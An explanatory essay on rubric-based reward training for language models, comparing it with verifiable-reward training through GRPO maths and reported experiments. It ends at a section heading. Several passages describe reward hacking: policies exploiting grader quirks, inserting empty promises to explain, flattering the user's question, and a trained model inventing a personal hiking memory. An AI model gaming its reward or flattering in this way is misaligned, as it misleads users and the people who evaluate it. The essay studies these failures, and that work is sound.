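# Can Rubric Rewards Extend the Gains of Verifiable-Reward Training to Tasks Without Checkable Answers?

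## What verifiable rewards are, and what a rubric puts in their place

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. A second language model, the grader, compares each answer with a written list of criteria, the rubric, and the result is the reward. Since 2025 researchers have applied the method to medical advice, research reports, multi-step tasks that use tools, and creative writing. The idea came from an earlier, simpler method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program decides whether an answer is right. RLVR has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether rubrics can bring similar gains to tasks that no program can check, and much of the disagreement concerns what changes when a rubric replaces the program.

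### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different answers, some better than others. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. It samples several answers from the model, called the policy, and gives each one a number, called the reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. After thousands of rounds, the policy regularly produces a kind of answer that it produced only occasionally at first.

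A reward of 0.6 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this field, compares each answer with its siblings. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question. If $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards (a measure of how widely they vary), an answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

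$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Answers that score above the group's average have a positive advantage, and the update makes them more probable and those below the average less probable. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to that under the old one. It caps the benefit of moving this ratio too far in one update and subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

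Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to a mathematics problem and a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the policy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts with rare successes can be the hardest ones. If all sixteen answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns little from the question. *RePO* (2025) traces this weakness to tasks that are too easy or too hard and to policies whose answers vary too little. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group also changes nothing, because the advantages depend only on differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt.

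### Why a program makes a strong reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Its reward function gives 10 points if a check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that a short program can test. RLVR is defined by the source of its reward and does not depend on GRPO, since *Tulu 3* used PPO.

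DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took the method much further. The company trained a base model by GRPO with rewards from fixed rules, skipping the usual stage of imitating human-written examples. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked place, where a program compared it with the known answer. For code, a program ran a set of tests. The model also received a reward for correct formatting, which had the same weight as the reward for accuracy. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are numbers.

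Each step of that run used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training lasted 10,400 steps, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers, which no panel of experts could do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. An answer key has the first four almost by construction. The fifth is weaker because each answer is either right or wrong, though averaging over many examples gives a graded measure. Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key or a test suite, each check takes almost no effort.

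Another advantage of a program is that it can check an answer without being able to solve the problem. A few lines of code that compare two numbers will reward a lucky guess as much as an answer reached by rigorous reasoning, but they will still separate right answers from wrong ones after the policy has become better at mathematics than whoever wrote the code.

The same example shows the limits of the check. DeepSeek's reward did not constrain the reasoning, so a correct number reached by bad steps received the same reward as one reached by good steps. *Tulu 3* reports higher test scores on each task that the team trained on, but the average across all evaluations was not guaranteed to rise and tended to fall when the policy moved far from its starting point. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that gains in "reasoning"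 should count as provisional until researchers control for side effects, such as models answering more often when they should decline and stating their confidence less accurately. Verifiable rewards therefore set a real standard for rubric rewards to meet, but they do not guarantee general improvement.

### Where there is no answer key

DeepSeek's results show the limits of training with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well on mathematics and science questions but poorly on open requests, with a win rate of 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference. The final DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.6% after further stages that included supervised training on general data and a learned reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people (or here, another language model) would prefer. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because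 longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the reward rises while quality stalls or falls. Training with rule-based rewards had run for 10,400 steps. The company says that dependable rewards for writing are hard to construct.

Wei's examples suggest why. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. A poem lacks even his first property, because readers disagree about which poem is better.

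Medical questions can require judgement even when a formula gives a number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RaR-Medicine, a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts, and prints one of them in full. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula, base deficit times body weight times 0.3, gives 780 mEq. The reference answer, which stands in for an expert's judgement, works through the formula but recommends about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly could harm the patient.

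A program that looked for 780 would reward the unsafe dose. One that looked for 150 would reject a doctor's answer of "100 to 150", and it would pass an answer that gave the right dose with no explanation or a wrong one. A program can check the number, but the quality of the answer depends mostly on other things, such as a correct explanation.

Before rubrics, trainers had two main substitutes for a program that checks answers. They could train a reward model on human comparisons, but this takes many comparisons and, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, the model tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Or they could use a Likert judge, a language model that gives each answer one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. The mark is easy to get, but the judge has to work out anew each time what a good answer to the question would contain.

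### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric sets out in advance the criteria for judging an answer. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria. The criteria are written in plain language and explicitly organised, and they divide quality into independent parts, each of which an evaluator can verify reproducibly. Some rubrics score a few broad dimensions on a scale. The rubrics that matter most for training are what Chen and colleagues call atomic, meaning that each criterion is a statement an answer either meets or does not.

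Either a person or a model can write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, and gave the model each question with its reference answer. They told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. The models sorted the criteria into four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover key reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover helpful extras, and pitfalls cover common mistakes in answers to the question.

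Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. The rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and the verdict $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The rubric reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR is the special case in which $k = 1$ and the only criterion is "the answer matches the key", so the formula returns 1 or 0. The algebra is correct, but the comparison is a little misleading because the inputs may differ greatly in reliability. In RLVR a program computes $c_1$, while in rubric training a language model usually decides each $c_j$ by reading the response.

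The formula describes explicit aggregation. The grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and ordinary arithmetic turns the verdicts into a reward. With seven criteria and sixteen sampled answers, one prompt requires 112 verdicts. The separate verdicts show which criteria an answer lost points on. But a person must choose the weights, and Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums brittle.

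In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The criteria have category labels but no numerical weights, so the grader decides how to balance them. This is much closer to what a Likert judge does. In the prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used, both return one integer from 1 to 10, and the main difference is that the implicit grader is also given the rubric and told to score by it.

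### The bicarbonate rubric, scored by hand

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights for explicit aggregation at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria, shortened here. The last column shows the scores for an invented answer that gets the dose and the explanation right but leaves out some of the patient's laboratory values and does not interpret the base deficit.

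| Criterion | Category | Weight | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 | met |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | met |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and bicarbonate level | Important | 0.7 | not met |
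| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | not met |
| Warns of the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | met |

The weights add up to 5.3. The answer misses the criteria weighted 0.7 and 0.3, so it earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. The printed rubric words the pitfall as a fault, an answer that "does not mention" the risks, but Gunjal and colleagues explain that they score pitfalls in positive form, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. The table follows this scoring rule.

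A different answer could meet every criterion except the second. It calculates 780 mEq, explains that only part of this should be given at first, and warns about overcorrection, but never tells the doctor how much to give. It loses 1.0 and also earns 4.3 out of 5.3. The instructions for writing the rubric call a criterion essential if missing it makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum can't represent invalidity. GRPO would give both answers the same advantage, although only one answers the question.

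Suppose next that the first answer also contains the sentence "bicarbonate will not lower the patient's potassium". This is false, and the error matters in practice because bicarbonate can move potassium from the blood into the cells. None of the seven criteria mentions potassium, so the verdicts and the reward of 0.81 don't change, and nothing in the update discourages the false sentence. Under implicit aggregation, the grader could detect the error and lower the score, but only by going beyond its instructions, which are to rate how well the answer satisfies the rubric.

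An obvious fix is to add a general criterion such as "contains no factual errors", and one of the generic rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested includes a similar item. But a grader needs medical knowledge to apply this criterion to a medical answer, whereas it only needs to read the answer to check whether it recommends about 150 mEq.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all sixteen sampled answers apply the formula correctly, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward and does not affect the advantage. Only the criteria on which the current answers differ affect training, and these may be the optional ones.

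### What it would take to carry the gains over

A rising rubric reward does not by itself show that rubrics have extended RLVR's gains in mathematics to medical advice, because the policy may have learned to write what this particular grader accepts. The improvement must also be confirmed by an independent evaluator, meaning a model, panel or person that scores answers after training and gave no reward during it. Learning a grader's quirks is rarely a concern in mathematics, because answers can be tested against an answer key, which does not share any judge's quirks.

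The improvement also has to include qualities that the rubric does not list. People who ask for medical advice want it to be sound throughout, including on potassium, and the rubric's seven criteria are only a sample of what that involves. If training improves the sampled points but leaves the rest unchanged or makes it worse, the policy has only learned to satisfy the rubric.

Using a language model as the grader might also limit how far training can improve the policy. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such judges struggle to evaluate answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. A program that compares numbers sets no such limit. A good rubric could loosen it by supplying knowledge that the grader lacks, as the 150 mEq criterion does. The gains can carry over in full only if the policy can keep improving beyond the grader's ability.

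HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that recurs in the evidence on these requirements, contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them in all. A language model checks each answer against the criteria for its conversation, so a HealthBench score is itself a rubric score.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the questions were chosen because two experts answered each one correctly and most skilled non-experts with web access did not. Every question has a known answer, and random guessing gets 25% right on average.

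Gunjal and colleagues report gains on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench closely resembles the training task, with free-form answers and many criteria, but a language model scores the answers. GPQA-Diamond almost entirely avoids relying on a model's judgment, because a program reads the chosen letter and a model is used only when that fails. However, its answers are single letters, which contain very little of what a patient or doctor would want from an answer about bicarbonate.

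## The case that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable answers

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that RLVR is limited to a narrow set of tasks because it depends on questions with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but finite in number. On the optimistic view, rubrics would remove this dependence and keep the rest of the method. The policy would still sample many answers, and GRPO would reinforce the better ones, as determined by an explicit standard.

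### RLVR as a rubric with one criterion

Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, so rubric rewards generalize verifiable ones. GRPO needs only a number for each answer, so one training run can mix mathematics problems that a program checks with medical questions that a language model grades. A single rubric can also combine both kinds of check. If a user asks for a summary of under 200 words that a child could follow, a program can count the words and a language model can judge whether a child could follow it.

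But the formula has no term for mistaken verdicts. Suppose a grader passes an answer that fails a criterion with probability $a$, and fails an answer that meets it with probability $b$. On average, its verdicts on a good answer and a bad one then differ by

$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

A program that compares two numbers makes almost no such errors, so the difference is close to 1. For a grader with both error rates at 10%, it is 0.8. Training can still work with that grader, because the better answer scores higher on average and random errors cancel out over many samples.

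Errors that depend on wording are more serious. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of plain answers that lack an explanation, but 60% when such answers open with a confident promise to explain, GRPO will reinforce the promise because it raises the reward even when no explanation follows. Whether the gains carry over therefore depends on how large the grader's errors are and whether the policy can learn a pattern in them.

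### Smaller judgements and partial credit

Supporters expect written criteria to make such errors rarer. *DR Tulu* (2025), a report on training a model for long research tasks, argues that concrete, well-defined items leave less room for a judge's biases and give more consistent scores across runs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) add that a Likert judge must also decide what to look for, which narrows the gap in difficulty between writing an answer and checking one, and that reinforcement learning depends on this gap.

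One of their examples is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. A language model judging without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages. When given a checklist that asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. A program that checked part of the list also failed to distinguish the two answers, giving both 100.

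The other argument is that a policy can learn from answers that meet only some of the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest frontier model met every criterion on 40.4% of 75 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. A policy that met each of twenty criteria 80% of the time, independently, would meet all twenty in about 1.2% of its answers, so about 83% of groups of sixteen answers would contain no complete success. If only complete successes earned a reward, the policy would learn nothing from those groups. If the reward were the share of criteria met, the policy's answers would average 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and GRPO could learn from the differences between them.

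*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, builds its method on this partial credit. The researchers derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used GRPO to train Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The grader, unlike the policy, sees supporting material from the documents, so it can check claims that it could not judge from its own knowledge.

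Partial credit can amplify grader noise, a drawback that supporters seldom mention. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight answers score 0.81 and eight score 0.80, their advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as if eight had solved a mathematics problem and eight had failed. This is useful when the 0.01 gap reflects a real difference in quality, but when the gap is noise, the policy gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. A pass-or-fail check would have given all sixteen answers the same reward and left the policy unchanged.

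### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested these arguments with Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. In addition to the medical prompts, half of which were about diagnosis, they prepared 20,625 science prompts. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them against the model-written rubrics. Training took 300 GRPO steps on one machine with eight graphics processors, a small run compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

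The comparison covered five rewards, with the same starting model and grader for each. Two came from Likert judges, one that saw only the prompt and the answer and one that also saw the reference answer (reference-Likert). A third used the same four generic criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. The last two used the prompt-specific rubrics, one with explicit aggregation and the other with implicit aggregation.

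Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over the plain Likert judge reached 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, though gpt-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 24% to about 31%. The advantage over reference-Likert was small but consistent.

The generic criteria did worse than the specific ones because, Gunjal and colleagues explain, they miss what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes its answers tend to contain. This fits the optimists' argument about checking, since a grader applying a general criterion faces much the same difficulty as a Likert judge. Dividing a judgement into parts doesn't seem to help much unless the parts also reflect knowledge of the particular task.

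### How much comes from the criteria

A rubric that GPT-4o writes from a reference answer gives the grader both a list of separate checks and much of the right answer. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient at a time, helps separate their effects. Gunjal and colleagues held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing, a subset they call HealthBench-1k, and used about 3,500 of the others for training.

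| Training method | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Likert judge | 23.9% |
| Likert judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or rubric criteria to the plain Likert judge gains about 8 points, and adding both gains 12. A grader with only a good reference answer therefore achieves much of the full method's gain, and the criteria add another 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses reference-Likert, but its lead in this table is 0.3 points.

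It is hard to judge how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Apparently the same recipe, in which o3-mini writes rubrics from reference answers and the same policy trains on the same pool, scores 35.9% in this ablation and 37.2% in another. A gap of about a point may just be variation between runs.

On HealthBench, a policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored about the same as one trained on rubrics written by o3-mini. Physicians also wrote the benchmark's scoring criteria, so the first policy had practised on the kind of criteria used in the test, yet it gained no advantage. This suggests that models can supply rubrics at a scale no panel of doctors could manage, at least when a reference answer is available.

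Other ablations changed the rubric. With only the essential criteria, the score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. Without the pitfall criteria, it stayed at 37.2%, which Gunjal and colleagues suspect is because models find it hard to predict another model's mistakes. Without the labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional, it was slightly higher, at 38.8%. The range of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weighting.

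They also varied which model wrote the rubrics, this time without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics gave the highest score, 34.2%, and Qwen-32B-Instruct's gave the lowest, 31.1%. Rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the policy, gave 31.9%. All these scores are below the 35.9% from rubrics written with a reference answer but well above the 23.9% from the Likert judge, so even a weak model's rubrics apparently worked much better than none.

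*Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic rubric generator, reports a similar experiment with a newer policy, Qwen3.5-9B, in which only the rubrics changed. Rubrics from the new generator, after two rounds of refinement, led to higher scores on held-out HealthBench conversations at every checkpoint than rubrics from the strongest earlier generator. Here too, though, the same model graded both the training answers and the test answers.

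### Help for small graders

If rubrics make grading easier, they should help weak graders most, and Gunjal and colleagues report that they do. They trained the same policy with each of four graders, using either a rubric or a plain Likert prompt.

| Grader during training | With rubric | Likert only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
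| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

The smallest grader gained the most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, and GPT-4o-mini gained more than either of the two larger Qwen models. The last row is therefore the main evidence for the claim about size. The table gives clearer evidence that a seven-billion-parameter grader with a rubric can train a policy about as well as a much larger grader without one. That matters for cost because a grader has to read millions of answers in a long run.

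In a separate study, Gunjal and colleagues tested the graders directly on 3,027 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a worse version of each answer, for instance by removing a safety warning or a dose, and people screened the altered versions. A grader succeeded when it gave the approved answer the higher score. Rubrics raised the success rate for graders of every size, especially small ones, and rubrics based on reference answers did better than rubrics written without them.

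The last comparison may be partly circular. The model probably wrote the rubric from the same reference answer that served as the approved answer in the pair. If so, the rubric describes one of the two answers being compared. The altered version differs from the approved one in exactly the sort of detail that such a rubric would list. In training, the policy's answers don't come in such pairs, and a grader has to compare answers that may all be far from the reference.

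### Instructions, writing and tone

Medicine and science still have facts that an expert could look up. Two other projects tried rubrics on ordinary requests, where much of what a user wants is not a matter of fact.

Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways answers could fail. These became yes-or-no questions weighted from 0 to 100. The larger model then scored two new answers from the model being trained on every question, 25 times each, and the code averaged the results. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as the presence of a keyword, the average also included the program's result.

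Viswanathan and colleagues trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. They kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one question and marked the better answer in each pair. DPO then made the marked answer more probable relative to the other answer in the pair. The policy does not sample new answers as it improves, so the result is indirect evidence about GRPO with rubrics.

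The design does allow a clean comparison, because the policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and the prompts stayed the same while the source of the preferences changed. Skywork in the table is a reward model trained on preference data, and it ranked near the top of the public leaderboard for reward models.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
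| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, whose prompts contain many explicit requirements. The preference-trained reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which contain more general requests and report how often the model's answer beats one from a reference model. Its lead was wide on AlpacaEval, where the checklist's gain shrinks to 0.9 points after a correction for answer length. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because the checklist did worse on the general requests, which lie further from checkable answers.

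The paper's strongest evidence for rubrics is that the same 72-billion-parameter judge improved the policy on all four benchmarks when given a checklist and made it worse on all four without one. The checklist's quality also mattered. The FollowBench score was 75.3 when the larger model saw the small models' attempts before writing the checklist, and 72.8 when it worked from the instruction alone.

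Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group, extended rubric rewards to writing and emotional conversation. They built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by human experts, language models or both, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on only about 5,000 prompts. They trained the model on instruction following first and on creative and social tasks second, in response to what they call the seesaw effect. A model trained only on creative and empathetic rubrics lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following benchmarks, and one trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on a benchmark of emotional intelligence.

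Their reward was also more than a weighted sum. An answer that fails a critical criterion can lose the reward from all the others, which addresses the bicarbonate answer that gets everything right except the dose. They used the same device against reward hacking. In early runs the policy learned to exploit particular criteria, so they examined answers with suspiciously high rewards. In later stages they gave a score of zero to any answer that praised the user's question or itself. Viswanathan and colleagues made a similar fix after some of their early policies learned to write an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. Supporters can fairly count this as an advantage, because a person can read a rubric, see what the policy has exploited and add a criterion, which is much harder with a reward model's millions of parameters.

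Across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, the model's average score rose from 65.29 to 70.50, which is 2.4 points above DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues compared their model only with its starting point and DeepSeek-V3, not with a model trained on the same prompts using a Likert judge or a reward model. Their result shows that a model can improve when trained with rubrics, but not how much the rubrics contributed.

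The paper's own sample answers are mixed. One rubric calls for short, plain sentences and no clichés. When a user asks the starting model when it has felt most alive, it replies that it has no such moments and offers to help the user think about the question. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and a body that was "a symphony of ache". This answer is more expressive, but it is invented and does not seem to meet the rubric's requirement for plain sentences.

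### Results on tests that a program scores

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is a different kind of evidence from the gain on HealthBench, because phrasing can't make a wrong multiple-choice answer right. The gain also carried over to a new format, since the policy had trained on free-form answers. It can't come from the policy learning to write in ways that gpt-4o-mini scores highly, unless that also helps it answer physics questions.

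The gain is also small. If the Likert-trained policy answered a third of the 198 questions correctly, a relative gain of 7% would amount to four or five more correct answers. Gunjal and colleagues give confidence intervals over ten runs, but the runs differ in the order of the answer choices, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs or the uncertainty from having so few questions.

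The training data also limit what the GPQA-Diamond result shows. Gunjal and colleagues chose science prompts to match the benchmark's subjects, and the questions often had a definite answer. In one printed example, the reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, and the first essential criterion requires the response to identify exactly that. Training on thousands of such criteria is close to RLVR with extra criteria added, and Gunjal and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the same questions with answer matching alone. The result is good evidence that rubrics can teach factual correctness when their author had the right answer, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for questions whose answer nobody knows.

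Huang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their model with rubrics on instructions, style and empathy. They report that its general abilities held up, and its average over five reasoning tests barely moved, from 73.80 to 73.37. Among those tests, its score fell from 63.00 to 60.35 on GPQA-Diamond, a drop of about five questions, and from 63.77 to 59.43 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose by 4.17 points, but that is little more than one of the exam's 30 problems. These results don't suggest that rubric training on one subject improves reasoning in general.

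IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format or length, allows a similar check on the checklists. Checklist training raised the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction from 75.0% to 77.3% under loose scoring, which tidies the answer before checking it, and from 72.5% to 72.6% under strict scoring. The alternatives lowered the strict score, to 68.9% with the same judge and no checklist and to 68.0% with the Skywork reward model. The main benefit of the checklist on this test was that it avoided the drop caused by the other model-based rewards.

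More recent work reports larger transfer after changing the training method. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test, gives the policy extra help with the capabilities where it is weak, and assigns credit for each capability separately, so that a gain in one is not hidden in a single total. Its best result on scientific question answering is 7.43 above the initial policy and 7.60 above training without this structure. If both figures come from the same test, training without the structure left the policy slightly worse than it started, which would count against the simpler claim that any reasonable rubric reward carries over to science questions.

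### Rubric rewards in developers' own models

Developers have also begun to use rubric rewards in large training runs. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's one-trillion-parameter model, describes a joint reinforcement learning stage. Nain (2025), in a summary of the report, notes that this stage combines RLVR with a "self-critique" rubric reward. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), programs give the rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, while for subjective tasks such as creative writing the model acts as its own critic, using rubrics to compare pairs of answers.

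This is considerable support for the optimistic view, since a developer chose the method for one of the largest open models of its time. But the joint stage trains one model with both kinds of reward, so we cannot tell from the finished model's scores how much the rubrics contributed. The method also differs from that of Gunjal and colleagues, who used a separate, fixed model to score each answer individually, whereas Kimi K2 judges its own answers in pairs.

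*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail about the grader. Step-DeepResearch is an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports. A rubric grader provides most of the reward for the report-writing stage. The need to limit computation influenced the grader's design, because grading one report against a full rubric with a large model would take dozens of calls, too many for a long training run. Viswanathan and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Grading took about four days on eight graphics processors, while training each model took about three hours.

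Step-DeepResearch therefore trained its own grader. A strong model scored reports against rubrics and explained its verdicts, and the grader learned to reproduce them, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The programmatic check in that second stage compared the grader's verdicts with the strong model's, so it measured agreement with another language model. The report describes the resulting reward as affordable without a loss of signal quality, and adds that good rubrics often matter more than a strong grader for agreement with human experts.

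The same developers at first had their graders choose among three verdicts for each criterion, one of them "partially satisfied". Strong models agreed less with one another and with human experts on that middle verdict, so the developers converted the three verdicts into two. An answer can still earn part of the total by meeting some criteria and missing others, but each criterion is now all or nothing.

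## The case that rubric rewards are a form of LLM judging

Sceptics regard a rubric as a longer prompt for an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares other models' answers. They point to Step-DeepResearch, which trained its grader to reproduce the verdicts of a stronger language model, so every reward for meeting a criterion still came from a model reading text. On this view, rubric rewards have the known weaknesses of LLM judging, and the success of verifiable-reward training in mathematics is a poor guide to what they can do.

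The difference between a verifier and a rubric grader is clearest in code. Suppose a policy writes a function that sorts a list. A test suite runs the function on 3, 1, 2 and checks whether the output is 1, 2, 3. Comments that praise the function can't change the output. The policy can still cheat, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, but a developer can defeat this with new inputs. A rubric grader only reads the answer, so any sentence in it can affect the verdict on any criterion. The policy gets the same reward whether a sentence meets a criterion or just leads the grader to mark it as met.

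The sceptical argument has four premises:

- A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion.
- Often another language model wrote the criteria, so its mistakes enter the reward as well.
- A language model's verdicts contain systematic errors, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit them if it runs long enough.
- A rubric leaves enough of these errors in place for the policy to exploit.

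If all four hold, training on a rubric reward should improve the answers for a while and then raise only the score. RLVR's large gains came from long runs, and rubric rewards could not support runs that long.

### Who decides, and who writes the criteria

Supporters of rubrics mostly accept that a language model is doing the judging. Wolfe, who favours the method, writes that "a rubric is just a scoring prompt" with detailed criteria, and he says rubrics developed gradually as judge prompts became more specific. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, treat rubric grading as one of several ways to run an LLM judge. *The Fine-Tune That Overfit to Your Eval Rubric* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, draws the sceptical conclusion that a rubric in practice describes "what a particular judge model, prompted in a particular way, will mark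 as quality".

The description best fits implicit aggregation, the variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. It fits least well where a program checks some of the criteria, such as a word limit. But a task whose rubric consists mostly of such criteria was already close to RLVR, so this exception matters little for medical advice or essays.

Language models often write the rubrics as well, but this matters less than their role as graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two typical cases in which a rubric that a language model wrote directly from the prompt gave full reward to a poor answer. A perfect grader would not have prevented this if the criteria never mentioned the defect. Physicians can leave things out too, and in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, policies trained on physicians' rubrics did no better than policies trained on o3-mini's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based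 Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) separates two sources of failure. Graders may mark criteria as met when stronger graders do not, and rubrics may favour worse answers even when a strong grader applies them. The sceptical argument requires only that graders make mistakes, because a language model would still have to read the answers even if experts wrote every criterion.

### Whether training finds the errors

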